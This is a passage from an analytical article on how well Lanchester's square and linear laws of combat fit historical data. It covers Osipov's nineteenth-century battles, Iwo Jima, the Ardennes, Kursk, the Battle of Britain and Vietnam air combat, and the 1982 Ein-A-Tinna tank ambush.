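| 150,000 or more | 13 | 310 | 246 | 299 | 348 |

Osipov blamed the longer fronts of very large armies, which leave the extra men without targets. Weiss's later finding about the American Civil War is consistent with this explanation. But the exponent in Osipov's list does not fall steadily as battles get larger. The middle group is close to the linear law, and the largest battles lie between the two laws. The figure of 1.5 is an average over groups with quite different exponents.

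Another reason was that the weaker side usually defended, often from good ground that it had fortified. In six of the more recent battles on his list, the attackers lost 180,000 men, 52 per cent more than the formula with the exponent of 1.5 predicts. They were the larger side in four of the six.

Osipov also suggested that a larger army forms denser lines, which are easier to hit. If density rises with the square root of numbers, a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers and on the square root of its own. In Bracken's general equations, this means p = 1 and q = 0.5, which gives an exponent of exactly 1.5. But Osipov had no measurements of density and described the formula as empirical.

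Osipov expected longer-range weapons to bring battles closer to the square law, because more of the larger army could then fire at once. In his figures, the square law's error is 31 per cent of predicted losses for the battles of 1805 to 1859 and only 6 per cent for those of 1866 to 1905, but the improvement comes entirely from Königgrätz in 1866. Without that battle, the later error is about 30 per cent. At Königgrätz, 222,000 Prussians lost 10,000 men and 215,000 Austrians lost 43,000. The armies were almost equal in size, so the difference in losses has little to do with numbers, and Osipov himself gave the battle as an example of the effect of weapons.

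At Austerlitz, 83,000 Russians and Austrians fought Napoleon's 75,000 men and lost 27,000 to his 12,000. Every formula predicted an allied loss of only 11,000. Osipov explained that Napoleon had met parts of the allied army separately and outnumbered each of them. He replaced the single battle with three, in which 20,000 allied troops faced 40,000 French, 15,000 faced 20,000, and 30,000 faced 40,000. The square law then gives an allied loss of 21,000, much closer to the actual 27,000. Austerlitz illustrates the defeat of an army in parts better than Trafalgar does, because the losses are available for comparison, but Osipov made the correction after seeing that the prediction had failed.

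### Problems with the data

The exponent depends heavily on what counts as a loss. The totals for killed and wounded imply an exponent of about 1.4. Adding prisoners, of whom the smaller armies lost 374,000 and the larger ones 54,000, raises it to about 2.5. Osipov had good reason to leave prisoners out, because soldiers mostly surrender once their side is beaten, and 260,000 of the prisoners came from two French defeats, Sedan and Metz.

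Other sources give different figures for the same wars. After compiling his list, Osipov added up the figures for 55 battles from a book by Otto Berndt, an Austrian staff officer. The larger sides had 4,780,000 men in total and the smaller ones 3,270,000, but their losses were nearly equal, at 472,000 and 489,000. This is close to the linear law, with an exponent of about 1.1.

Osipov objected that many of the men in Berndt's totals had hardly fought. In 22 of the 55 battles, losses did not exceed 10 per cent, and in some, armies of 40,000 to 60,000 had lost only a few hundred men. He preferred his own list because he had chosen mostly bloody battles, in which nearly everyone present had to take part. This was a sensible way to find fully engaged armies, but it meant selecting battles by their losses, which he was trying to explain.

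Osipov's treatment of the Battle of Aspern in 1809 determines whether the larger or the smaller sides had higher total losses in Berndt's battles. Berndt gave the French 90,000 men and 42,000 losses, and the Austrians 75,000 men and 22,000 losses. Osipov pointed out that only 35,000 French had fought on the first day and that some of their corps had not fought on the second, so he counted the French as the smaller side even when adding up Berndt's figures. Counting them as the larger side would bring the larger sides' total losses to about 492,000, against 469,000 for the smaller sides.

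Osipov concluded that history could not settle the matter, because the records counted the men on the rolls rather than the men who fought, whom his theory concerned. Helmbold and Rehm corrected several errors in his tables and found that none affected his main conclusions. They value the work above all for testing equations of combat against data, and know of no comparable test until Joseph Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima. According to Lawrence, Osipov's work seems to have had no influence on Soviet military analysis, and a Soviet journal drew attention to it only in 1988.

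## Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

For each battle, Osipov had only one figure for each army's strength and one for its losses, so he could compare battles but not trace how any of them unfolded. Later analysts had daily records from three campaigns of the Second World War. The square law closely matches the American record from Iwo Jima, but nobody kept a daily count of the Japanese side. Daily figures exist for both sides in the Ardennes and at Kursk, and no simple version of Lanchester's equations fits them well.

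### Engel's study of Iwo Jima

American troops landed on Iwo Jima, a Japanese-held island in the Pacific, on 19 February 1945, and their casualty records run to 26 March. J. H. Engel used these records to test the square law in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954). *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeats the calculation and prints the daily figures. Engel counted the Americans in action each day as those who had landed minus the killed, wounded and missing. The count starts at 54,000, with 6,000 more men landing on day 3 and 13,000 on day 6. The garrison had 21,500 men and received no reinforcements.

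To allow for the later landings, Engel added a reinforcement term P, the number of troops arriving on a given day. With A for the Americans and B for the Japanese, the equations become:

dA/dt = P − bB

dB/dt = −aA

He first worked out the American kill rate, assuming the whole garrison of 21,500 was out of action by day 36. The daily numbers of Americans in action add up to about 2.03 million man-days. Dividing 21,500 by this total gives 0.0106, or one Japanese casualty for every 94 American man-days.

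Engel used this rate to calculate how many Japanese were left each day. He divided American losses over the first 29 days by the sum of these daily numbers, which gave a Japanese kill rate of 0.0544, or one American casualty for every 18 Japanese man-days. He left out the final week because American commanders had declared the island secure by then, and he expected the fighting to be different.

| Day | Americans in action, recorded | Americans in action, predicted |
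|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| 2 | 50,945 | 51,692 |
| 6 | 66,150 | 66,447 |
| 13 | 59,544 | 60,357 |
| 20 | 56,055 | 55,999 |
| 28 | 52,730 | 52,972 |
| 36 | 52,135 | 51,916 |

The largest error, on day 13, is about 800 men, or 1.4 per cent.

The two kill rates give the Japanese a quality advantage of 5.1 to 1, yet the Americans won. Under the square law, the garrison was a match for 21,500 × √5.1 Americans, or about 48,700, so the 54,000 men of the first landing were just enough to win. By Engel's equations, they would have fought for about two months without reinforcements and ended with 23,000 men. The 19,000 reinforcements cut American casualties from about 31,000 to 21,000. If all 73,000 men had landed on the first day, casualties would have been about 19,000. Under the linear law, a garrison with the same advantage in quality would have been a match for about 110,000 Americans.

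The ratio of 5.1 reflects the conditions of the battle as well as the quality of the soldiers. The Japanese had spent months preparing caves, concrete positions and minefields, and had already aimed their mortars at the landing beaches. The American kill rate includes kills by naval guns and aircraft, although their crews are not counted among the 73,000.

### What the American record cannot settle

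Johnson objects that Engel tested the law on the same data he used to set its kill rates, and that he judged the fit by laying one graph over another. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, used revised figures for the battle and a formal measure of error, and still found a close fit.

Stymfal measures the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and gets 0.994 for Engel's prediction. But the number of men in action is easy to predict, because it changes little from day to day except when troops land, and the landings are known in advance. Daily losses are harder to predict, and their R², calculated from the figures in Stymfal's thesis, is about 0.68. The predicted losses decline almost in a straight line, from 1,170 on the first day to 27 on the last. The actual losses were more erratic, with 1,118 on day 13 and 204 on day 14.

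Other laws also produce a steady decline in American losses. After the last landing, American numbers fell by only about a fifth, so we can treat them as roughly constant. Under both the square law and the linear law, American losses are then proportional to the number of Japanese still fighting. The main difference is that the garrison loses about the same number of men each day under the square law and about the same percentage under the linear law. Testing for this difference directly would require the missing Japanese counts.

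Stymfal fitted several laws to the American figures using Bracken's general equations, in which a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to the power p and its own numbers raised to the power q. The logarithmic law is the case in which losses depend only on the side's own numbers.

| Law | p | q | Numbers exponent k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.994 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
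| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.941 |
| Best fit with p and q free | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.995 |

The best fit is almost exactly the square law, but many other combinations of p and q have an R² above 0.99. The search covered only values from 0 to 1.5, and since the best q lies at the edge of this range, Stymfal suspects that a negative value would fit better.

The result for the logarithmic law shows how little the American figures reveal about the Japanese. In the fitted version, the garrison loses about half its men every day and has fewer than 200 left after a week, but the real garrison fought on for about five weeks. The law still scores 0.941 because its prediction of American losses does not depend on Japanese numbers.

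The linear law's lower score depends partly on a limit that Stymfal calls mostly arbitrary. The garrison never quite reaches zero under that law, so he required it to have no more than 200 men on day 36. To meet this limit, the fitted model halves the garrison about every five days, which puts too many of the American losses early in the battle. A looser limit might give a better fit.

American and Japanese total losses at Iwo Jima were nearly equal, so the linear law puts the quality ratio at about 1, while the square law puts it at 5.1. The Americans win under both laws with the force they actually sent. With 30,000 men and no reinforcements, they would win only under the linear law.

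Iwo Jima suited the square law unusually well. The defenders fought almost to the last man, and the two sides never switched between attack and defence. Even so, not all the Americans could fight at once. For the first four days, part of the force fought around Mount Suribachi in the south. According to Stymfal, this did not weaken the attack in the north, because the front there had no room for more men.

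### Estimating p and q from daily records

Daily figures for both sides make it possible to estimate p and q without first assuming a law. Taking logarithms of Bracken's equation for side A's losses gives

log(A's daily losses) = log b + p × log B + q × log A

Each day gives one such equation for each side. An analyst can then look for the values of a, b, p and q that best fit all the equations together, and calculate k from p and q.

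This works only if numbers vary enough during the battle. If an army shrinks by a tenth, its expected losses fall by 10 per cent when q is 1 and by 19 per cent when q is 2. A difference this small is hard to detect when other factors can cut losses by four-fifths from one day to the next, as they did at Iwo Jima.

Estimating k is also difficult when both armies shrink in the same proportion. If each falls to a fraction s of its original size, daily losses on both sides change by a factor of s to the power p + q. We can therefore estimate the sum of the exponents from the record, but k depends on their difference. The square law and the logarithmic law both have a sum of 1, so they would fit such a battle equally well, although doubling an army's numbers offsets a fourfold disadvantage in quality under the square law and none under the logarithmic law.

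### The Ardennes

The Ardennes campaign began in December 1944 with a German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, used a new database covering 15 December to 16 January. He combined tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and manpower into one weighted measure of strength for each side. He also added a factor to adjust the loss rates for which side was attacking that day.

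The linear law gave the best fit. Bracken's factor for attack and defence favoured the attacker, the opposite of what the three-to-one rule for prepared positions would suggest.

Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, extended the analysis to the entire campaign, added air sorties and estimated the parameters by linear regression. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, which gives k = −2. Taken literally, these exponents mean that doubling an army's size would multiply its losses by eight, regardless of how many enemies it faced. More plausibly, the enemy's numbers varied too little during the campaign to have a visible effect on losses.

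In a 2001 study, Chen and Chu kept the linear law but searched for the best moment to switch the equations between attack and defence. Stymfal reports that this improved on Bracken's fit. The timing of an attack can therefore affect the fit even when the exponents stay the same.

The results also depend on who counts as part of each force. MacKay notes that the Allies had about 0.8 support troops for each fighting soldier, while the Germans had about 0.5. Including support troops therefore raises Allied numbers by a fifth relative to German numbers.

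*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Lucas and Turkes calculated how well a wide range of parameter values fitted each battle, and found that many different combinations fitted about equally well. Small changes in the data or the fitting method could therefore greatly change the best-fitting exponents. None of the fits was good. For the Ardennes, R² was only about 0.3 and differed little between models.

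They found that none of the square, linear and logarithmic laws consistently did better than the others, and concluded that "it does not matter which of these laws you use" if the coefficients are right. This is true for reproducing the losses of a past battle, but not for predicting a battle at different odds, as the example of 30,000 Americans at Iwo Jima shows.

### Kursk

Kursk was a huge battle between German and Soviet forces in July 1943. The Dupuy Institute and the US Army's Center for Army Analysis built a database from German and Russian archives, with daily figures for 15 days. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) used this database to test whether Lanchester's equations had fit poorly because the data counted troops who were not fighting. He compared three versions of the data: all combat forces in the campaign, only those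 in contact with the enemy, and only those actively fighting.

Lanchester's equations fitted the third version considerably better than the other two, and the linear law fitted best. Changing the relative weights of tanks, artillery and other forces made little difference. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, also divided the battle into phases and, according to Stymfal, they too found that the linear law fitted best. For the troops actually fighting, R² was 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

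The improvement makes sense. Suppose an army has 100,000 men but room for only 20,000 to fight at a time. Another 50,000 men would increase its recorded strength by half but hardly change either side's losses that day. Numbers would then seem to matter little, and the estimated exponents would be too close to zero. Random errors in the daily counts also push the estimates toward zero.

The linear and square laws both predict a Soviet win at Kursk if German quality is estimated from the same initial exchange ratio. MacKay chose the ratios in his main example to match the battle roughly, with twice the numbers on the Soviet side and three times the quality on the German side. The earlier battle of 1,000 units against 500 has the same ratios. Under the square law, the larger side wins that battle, although it initially loses 1.5 units for every one it destroys. An analyst who saw that exchange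 ratio but assumed the linear law would estimate the German advantage in quality at 1.5, and would still predict a Soviet win because the Soviet advantage in numbers is 2.

More recent work has not found a simple law that fits. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) separates tanks from artillery instead of combining them into one score. It compares a model in which only enemy tanks destroy tanks with one in which artillery destroys them as well.

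*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the square law by forecasting each day from the data of earlier days, which avoids Johnson's objection to Engel. At Kursk, the square law's R² is negative for both sides, however many earlier days go into the forecast, which means that its forecasts are worse than using the average daily loss. For the Germans, R² ranges from −0.6 to −10. At Iwo Jima, R² is between 0.57 and 0.93.

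The paper's own model does much better at Kursk, with an R² of about 0.98 for the Germans and 0.24 to 0.37 for the Soviets. It forecasts each side's strength from that side's own recent losses. In its simplest form, it predicts that an army that lost 1 per cent of its strength yesterday will lose about 1 per cent today. The forecast doesn't directly use the enemy's numbers, so its success isn't evidence of how many weak units can offset one strong one.

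### Larger samples of battles

If numbers vary too little within a battle, researchers can instead compare many battles with different odds. In the 1990s, D. S. Hartley and Robert Helmbold, who had also worked on the translation of Osipov's work, began by testing the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. It did not fit well, even when they divided the campaign into three phases with separate kill rates. According to Stymfal, they concluded that the square law was neither proven nor disproved as a general model of attrition.

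Hartley's analysis of a wider range of battles, which MacKay reports second-hand, suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75. Under these exponents, doubling the enemy's numbers raises an army's losses by 37 per cent, while doubling its own numbers raises them by 68 per cent. The numbers exponent is

k = 1 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.7

Doubling a force's numbers then offsets an enemy advantage in quality of only about 1.6 times, since 2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62. A force with half the numbers and twice the quality would win, although it would lose under the square law and only draw under the linear law. The larger side would also lose about 23 per cent more units per kill each time its numbers doubled relative to the enemy's.

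Other samples give even lower exponents. In 1977 Janice Fain analysed 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, in work the Dupuy Institute republished as *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). Most lasted only two or three days, so she expected a better fit than in long campaigns with frequent pauses. She used the method of D. Willard's earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905, comparing the ratio of the two sides' losses with the ratio of their numbers on logarithmic scales. The slope, k − 1, should be 1 under the square law and 0 under the linear law. Fain's text reverses these two values, but her equation agrees with the values here.

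Willard's slopes ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, which correspond to k between about 0.7 and 0.1. Fain's slope was −0.59, which corresponds to k of about 0.4. Taken literally, her figure means that doubling a force's numbers offsets an enemy advantage in quality of only about a third. But she warned that no straight line fitted her data well, and that a line sloping the other way would not have fitted much worse.

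The Dupuy Institute reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of engagements, 628 of which it used in one comparison. It found that the relationship between force ratios and exchange ratios looked mostly like noise. The pattern was about the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, which is evidence against Lanchester's view that modern weapons had replaced the linear law with the square law.

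Helmbold (1995), in *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, found that casualties had declined over about 400 years, in absolute numbers and as a share of the forces. If armies also grew over that time, a simple comparison of battles from different centuries would make large armies appear safer than they were. Helmbold therefore included the date and duration of each battle in his calculations, but the results still varied widely around the average.

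### How attack and defence can hide the square law

Most of these comparisons also mix the effect of numbers with the effect of attacking. Commanders prefer to attack when they have more men, and attackers often have to cross open ground against defenders in cover. The larger side may therefore suffer heavy losses because it is attacking, even if its numbers are a great advantage.

An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the square law is exactly right and all soldiers are equally good. In one battle, two equal armies meet in the open and lose the same number of men. In another, an army attacks a prepared position at Davis's break-even odds of three to one and loses three men for every defender lost.

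An analyst who knew only the troop numbers and losses would see that the army with three times as many men had an exchange ratio three times as bad. The line between the two battles would have a slope of −1, so the analyst would estimate k as 0, although its true value is 2.

Fain's data suggest that this problem is real. She repeated her calculation with scores for "combat potential" instead of numbers of men. The scores accounted for posture, terrain, weather and mobility, and sometimes morale and leadership. The slope changed from −0.59 to 0.47, which would raise k from about 0.4 to about 1.5. However, the scores combine numbers with quality, so the new k no longer measures the effect of numbers alone. They also depended partly on the judgments of analysts who already knew the results of the battles.

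Similar problems arise within a single campaign when an army switches from attacking to defending, as the Germans had to in the Ardennes. A model with constant kill rates attributes the resulting change in quality to numbers. Allowing the kill rates to change reduces the problem, but the analyst must then estimate more parameters from the same few weeks of data.

Large campaigns also combine many local fights. Bracken suggested that the square law should hold if both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law if the larger army usually has no local advantage in numbers. Daily totals for a whole front do not show which situation applied. Fain supports this explanation by citing a study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 per cent when the simulated units followed the tactics of the real ones.

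MacKay doubts that records of land battles will ever provide a good test. The square law describes constant fighting in which everyone takes part, and accurate daily counts are hard to keep in those conditions. Where good records exist, they are more likely to describe a series of small engagements. A cleaner test would keep quality fixed and vary only the numerical odds, which experimenters can do with ants or in computer games.

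## The Battle of Britain and other air campaigns

Lanchester devised the square law with aircraft in mind, and it seems to fit air combat better than land battles. Pilots aim at one enemy aircraft at a time, their targets have no trenches to hide in, and no front line keeps part of a larger force waiting in the rear. In a 1942 letter to *Engineering*, Lanchester still maintained that the law should describe air combat.

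Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested this expectation against records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam. They concluded that air combat does not follow the square law and that numbers help the attacker more than the defender.

### Daily sorties and losses in 1940

The Battle of Britain lasted from July to October 1940. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, first tried to win control of the air for a planned invasion, then turned to bombing civilian targets. Oldham, in *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer*, gives the starting strengths as 754 fighters for the Royal Air Force (RAF) against 1,029 German fighters and 1,259 bombers. The Dupuy Institute's *The Battle of Britain Data Base* (2019) describes the battle as an exception among air campaigns because historians can reconstruct an accurate daily account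 of both sides.

Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, took each side's sorties and losses for every day from 14 August to 30 October. (This is not the Johnson who criticised Engel's work on Iwo Jima.) A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and here the number of sorties takes the place of the number of units. As in the studies of land battles, they looked for the powers of each side's numbers that best matched the losses. The best fit was:

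British losses ∝ (German sorties)^1.2

German losses ∝ (German sorties)^0.9

Under the square law, British losses should be proportional to German sorties, and the fit is roughly consistent with this. German losses should be proportional to British sorties, but British sorties do not appear in the fit. When the Luftwaffe doubled its sorties, British losses rose by a factor of about 2.3 and German losses by a factor of about 1.9.

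The exchange ratio gives a more direct test, because it depends on relative numbers under the square law but not under the linear law. Horwood and colleagues found that relative numbers explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the exchange ratio.

Part of the reason may be that sorties are a poor measure of how many aircraft fought. Oldham points out that many British sorties were patrols that met no enemy aircraft or interceptions that missed the raid. Johnson and MacKay would have preferred figures for each raid, but the records do not exist. Random errors in the relative numbers hide some of the effect that numbers have on the exchange ratio. This favours the linear law, and the true effect may be stronger than it looks.

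### A separate exponent for each side

Bracken's equations use the same powers for both sides. If the powers can differ, each side has its own numbers exponent:

k = 1 + (power of its numbers in the enemy's losses) − (power of its numbers in its own losses)

In a talk at Oxford, MacKay explained the exponent in terms of what an extra sortie tends to cause. If it causes proportionate enemy losses and no extra losses of one's own, the exponent is 2. If it only adds to one's own losses, the exponent is 0. If it does neither, or both equally, the exponent is 1.

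The best fit gives an exponent of 1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.3 for the Germans and 1 for the British, because British sorties do not appear in it. Horwood and colleagues put the exponents at 1.3 and 0.8, presumably using a version of the fit that includes British sorties. With their values, doubling German numbers would offset a roughly 2.5-fold difference in quality, while doubling British numbers would offset only about a 1.7-fold difference.

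Unequal exponents also mean that the size of the fighting affects the exchange ratio. If both sides have the same exponent, doubling both forces leaves the ratio unchanged. With exponents of 1.3 and 0.8, the RAF would lose about 41 per cent more aircraft for each German one shot down if both forces doubled. In MacKay's plots, the size of the fighting explains just under 20 per cent of the variation in the exchange ratio. That is more than relative numbers explain, but most of the variation has other causes.

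Daily totals probably understate this difference between the sides. If the Luftwaffe sends twice as many raids of the same size and the RAF meets each one with as many fighters as before, both sides' losses double, whatever law applies within each raid. Horwood and colleagues argue that adding fights together in this way brings the two exponents closer to each other without changing their average. The true gap would then be wider than 0.5.

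The changing mix of German aircraft could exaggerate the gap. German sorties include both bombers and fighters, and Oldham reports that the number of fighters per bomber varied between three and five. If larger raids had more escorts per bomber, the average German aircraft in them was more dangerous, and this would appear in the fit as an effect of numbers.

### The Pacific, Korea and Vietnam

For the air war between the United States and Japan, Horwood and colleagues found exponents of 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese. They interpret the difference as the result of the Americans attacking and the Japanese defending. But according to a note to their article, the Japanese were on the defensive only in the first phase of the war, which accounts for 10 of the 56 data points, and the roles were then reversed. If the note is right, the side with the higher exponent was mostly defending.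 The note may have the phases in the wrong order, since the Americans were advancing in the later years. Even so, the Pacific figures support the theory less strongly than the British ones.

The best data come from Vietnam, where American records list the aircraft and losses on both sides in individual encounters between January 1965 and July 1967. Horwood and colleagues used 82 encounters involving F-4 fighters and 157 involving F-105 fighter-bombers. Most had fewer than ten aircraft on each side, and many had no losses, so they did not try to estimate exponents and tested only whether losses rose with the number of aircraft.

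| Losses | Did they rise with American numbers? | Did they rise with North Vietnamese numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese, against F-4s | Yes | Yes |
| North Vietnamese, against F-105s | No clear effect | Slightly |
| American | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Adding either an F-4 or a North Vietnamese fighter therefore tended to increase North Vietnamese losses. Horwood and colleagues conclude that the F-4s were right to fly in large groups and the North Vietnamese in small ones. North Vietnamese losses against F-4s depended strongly on the total number of aircraft in the fight, but only weakly, if at all, on which side had more.

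Sorties that never met the enemy do not distort these results. But numbers explained only 23 per cent of the variation in North Vietnamese losses against F-4s, and American losses were so rare that the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of North Vietnamese numbers.

John Warden, the US Air Force officer who designed the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, was an influential supporter of the opposite view. He claimed that a side's loss rate rises more than in proportion to the odds against it. As a wing commander in Germany in 1986, he told his pilots to think in terms of formations of 56 aircraft instead of the usual two or four. His evidence came from a 1970 study of monthly figures from Korea and of twelve Second World War campaigns. According to Horwood and colleagues, the Second World War figures support him but the Korean figures do not. However, the Second World War figures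 combine many fights, and the campaigns differed in the quality of each sortie as well as in numbers.

### Why numbers might help the attacker more

Horwood and colleagues explain the asymmetry by concealment. They draw on a model of guerrilla warfare that S. J. Deitchman published in 1962, in which the defenders can see the attackers but the attackers cannot see the defenders. The defenders' fire is aimed and the attackers' fire is unaimed. With A attackers and B defenders, the equations are:

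dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing and integrating gives

½aA² − bB = constant

The attackers have an exponent of 2 and the defenders an exponent of 1. As the defenders lose units, the remaining ones become harder to hit, so each attacker kills fewer of them. The attackers do not become harder to hit as they take losses. MacKay calculates that the attackers need either twice the quality or about 1.4 times the numbers that they would need if both sides could aim.

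For example, suppose that 100 attackers fight 50 defenders and that every unit initially kills at the same rate. If both sides can aim, the attackers win, losing 13 units. If only the defenders can aim, the attackers still win but lose 29.

In 1940, large German formations were easy to find, and radar stations and ground observers directed British fighters towards them. The German escorts found it harder to catch one or two squadrons that attacked and broke away. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, rotated squadrons through the battle area, and the Luftwaffe could not effectively attack the fighters based north of the Thames.

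This explanation only partly fits the data. In Deitchman's model, the attackers' losses depend on the number of defenders, but in the best fit for 1940, German losses depend on German numbers instead. In Vietnam, the defenders' losses against F-4s rose with both sides' numbers, as the model predicts, but American losses did not clearly rise with the number of defenders. Concealment would produce an asymmetry in the right direction, but nobody has measured its effect separately from the effects of weather, tactics or the mix of aircraft.

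### The dispute over Big Wings

The main tactical dispute of the Battle of Britain was over how many fighters should attack together. Keith Park, whose 11 Group defended south-east England, usually sent squadrons of 12 aircraft singly or in pairs. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded 12 Group to the north, wanted to assemble "Big Wings" of five or more squadrons before engaging. *Safety in Numbers* (Mackay and Price, 2011) traces the dispute to interwar RAF doctrine, which had moved away from Lanchester's ideas and allowed conflicting views of what concentration meant.

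Under the square law, Leigh-Mallory's case is strong, because five squadrons fighting one after another would have only a fifth of the strength of the same 60 aircraft in one wing. For a general exponent k, splitting a force into N equal parts multiplies its strength by N to the power 1 − k. With an exponent of 1, five squadrons are as strong separately as together. With the RAF's estimated exponent of 0.8, they would be about 38 per cent stronger separately. This last figure is very uncertain because it applies an exponent estimated from daily totals to single fights. It is safer to conclude only that the data show no sign of an advantage from massing.

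Massing also took time, which the equations leave out. A Big Wing had to assemble away from the enemy, and it often arrived after the bombers had hit their targets. Park had to guard against several possible raids at once, and he preferred one squadron above the enemy to three climbing from below. A large wing was also easier for German fighters to see and engage.

At an Air Ministry meeting in October 1940, officers agreed that "the more we could outnumber the enemy, the more we should shoot down". Horwood and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant, because the RAF needed to destroy as many German aircraft as possible for each one it lost. If 60 fighters shoot down five times as many aircraft as 12 but also lose five times as many, massing them has not improved that ratio. The meeting led to the removal of both Park and Dowding.

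Inflated victory claims made Big Wings look better than they were. In a crowded fight, several pilots could claim the same victim, and British claims rose almost in proportion to the square of British sorties. When Horwood and colleagues replace actual German losses with RAF claims, the British exponent rises from 0.8 to 1.5 and the German exponent falls from 1.3 to 0.8. An analyst working from these claims in 1940 would have concluded that the RAF should mass its fighters. MacKay notes that the RAF could have checked the claims, since many of the German aircraft had crashed in Britain. Leigh-Mallory sent large formations over France in 1941, and their pilots again overestimated their success while suffering heavy losses.

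### A simulated Battle of Britain

Oldham objects that fitting equations to daily totals cannot explain how Park's tactics worked. He instead built a simulation in which each aircraft follows simple rules for finding, attacking and evading the enemy. He used it to compare 60 British fighters in one wing with the same 60 in five separate squadrons, against German forces one to four times as large.

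British losses rose with German numbers to the power 1.02 for the Big Wing and 0.86 for Park's separate squadrons, which favours Park in very large battles. But the separate squadrons lost more fighters in smaller battles, and Oldham's fitted lines meet only at the top of the range he tested. Against 60 German aircraft, the Big Wing loses between five and six fighters and the separate squadrons about seven. Against 240, both lose about 22. The formation made no significant difference to German losses, so Oldham favours the Big Wing only as a way to limit British losses.

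Oldham also estimated how each side's losses depended on both sides' numbers in a wider set of simulated battles. With these results, the formula for k gives exponents of about 1.7 for the British and 2.8 for the Germans. Numbers matter far more in the simulation than in the historical record, although the attacker still gains more from them. Oldham warns that these estimates are not robust.

His simulation cannot settle the dispute, because in it the British always find the raid. This removes one of the main objections to Big Wings, that they often arrived too late. The simulation also treats Spitfires and Hurricanes as equally good and ignores wingmen. The separate squadrons engaged sooner and fought for longer, which may explain their higher losses, but getting to the bombers early was part of Park's purpose.

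### Numbers in a dogfight and in a campaign

Even under the linear law, an air force benefits from having more aircraft, since twice the numbers offset twice the quality. The evidence against the square law concerns only the extra advantage of concentrating those aircraft in the same fight.

In the first six months of 1944, the Luftwaffe shot down 2,216 Allied aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own. Horwood and colleagues see no sign in these figures that Allied numbers gave a decisive advantage in combat. But American combat sorties in Europe rose from about 50,000 in 1943 to 560,000 in 1944, while the Luftwaffe was running short of pilots and fuel and fighting on several fronts. With losses roughly equal, the side that could replace its aircraft and crews was bound to last longer. In 1940, the RAF had been the side with steady reinforcements.

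The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Geek of the week* uses Lanchester's equations to discuss a future air war with China, and ranks numbers ahead of persistence and technical quality. That ranking may be right for a long campaign, but the historical evidence gives little reason to calculate the benefit of greater numbers with the square law.

A favourable exchange ratio does not guarantee success. In air combat over North Vietnam, the United States shot down 137 aircraft and lost 67. The North Vietnamese still kept 60 to 75 interceptors for most of the war and continued to contest American raids.

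A defender can also succeed without shooting anyone down. During the Falklands War of 1982, commentators put the odds against Britain's Sea Harrier jets at about ten to one. Nigel Ward, who commanded one of the two main squadrons, sent them out in pairs. He argued that two pilots could easily keep track of each other among 10 or 15 opponents, who would struggle to tell friend from foe. Argentine pilots who detected a patrol often dropped their bombs and turned back. Lanchester's equations track only losses, so they leave out raids that defenders stop without either side losing an aircraft.

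## The 1982 ambush at Ein-A-Tinna

During the 1982 Lebanon war, about six Syrian tanks stopped an Israeli battalion of 30 near the village of Ein-A-Tinna. *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) uses the ambush to show how the square law changes when a force cannot use its full strength.

The Israelis were moving along a narrow mountain road in a single column and thought there were no Syrian troops in the village. According to Atkinson and colleagues, who rely on a 1984 article in *Military Review*, the first tank met heavy fire as it turned a horseshoe bend. The Syrians hit it, and the second tank drove past it and took up the fight. The Syrians hit that one too, and then the third. The battalion commander pulled back to regroup.

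On open ground, with equally good tanks on both sides, the square law gives the 30 Israeli tanks a fighting strength of 30² = 900 and the six Syrian tanks 6² = 36. The Israelis would have destroyed the Syrian force and lost less than one tank. To reach parity, each Syrian tank would have had to be 25 times as effective as an Israeli one. But at the bend, six Syrian tanks could fire at one Israeli tank, and only that tank could fire back.

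### When only part of a force can fight

Suppose that side A attacks along a road with room for only m of its units at a time. The others wait in reserve, where they can neither shoot nor be hit, and one moves up whenever the enemy destroys a unit at the front. Side B can use all its units. While side A still has a reserve, the equations are:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −am

Let A₀ and B₀ be the numbers at the start, and B₁ the number of defenders left when the reserve runs out. Dividing and integrating gives

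2am(A₀ − m) = b(B₀² − B₁²)

From then on, the ordinary square law applies to m attackers against B₁ defenders, who are at parity if am² = bB₁². Adding the two equations removes B₁. With μ for m/A₀, the fraction of side A that can fight at once, the parity condition for the whole battle is

bB₀² = μ(2 − μ) × aA₀²

This is the square law with the attackers' fighting strength multiplied by μ(2 − μ). If half of them can fight at once, the factor is 3/4, which they can offset with a kill rate a third higher or about 15 per cent more units.

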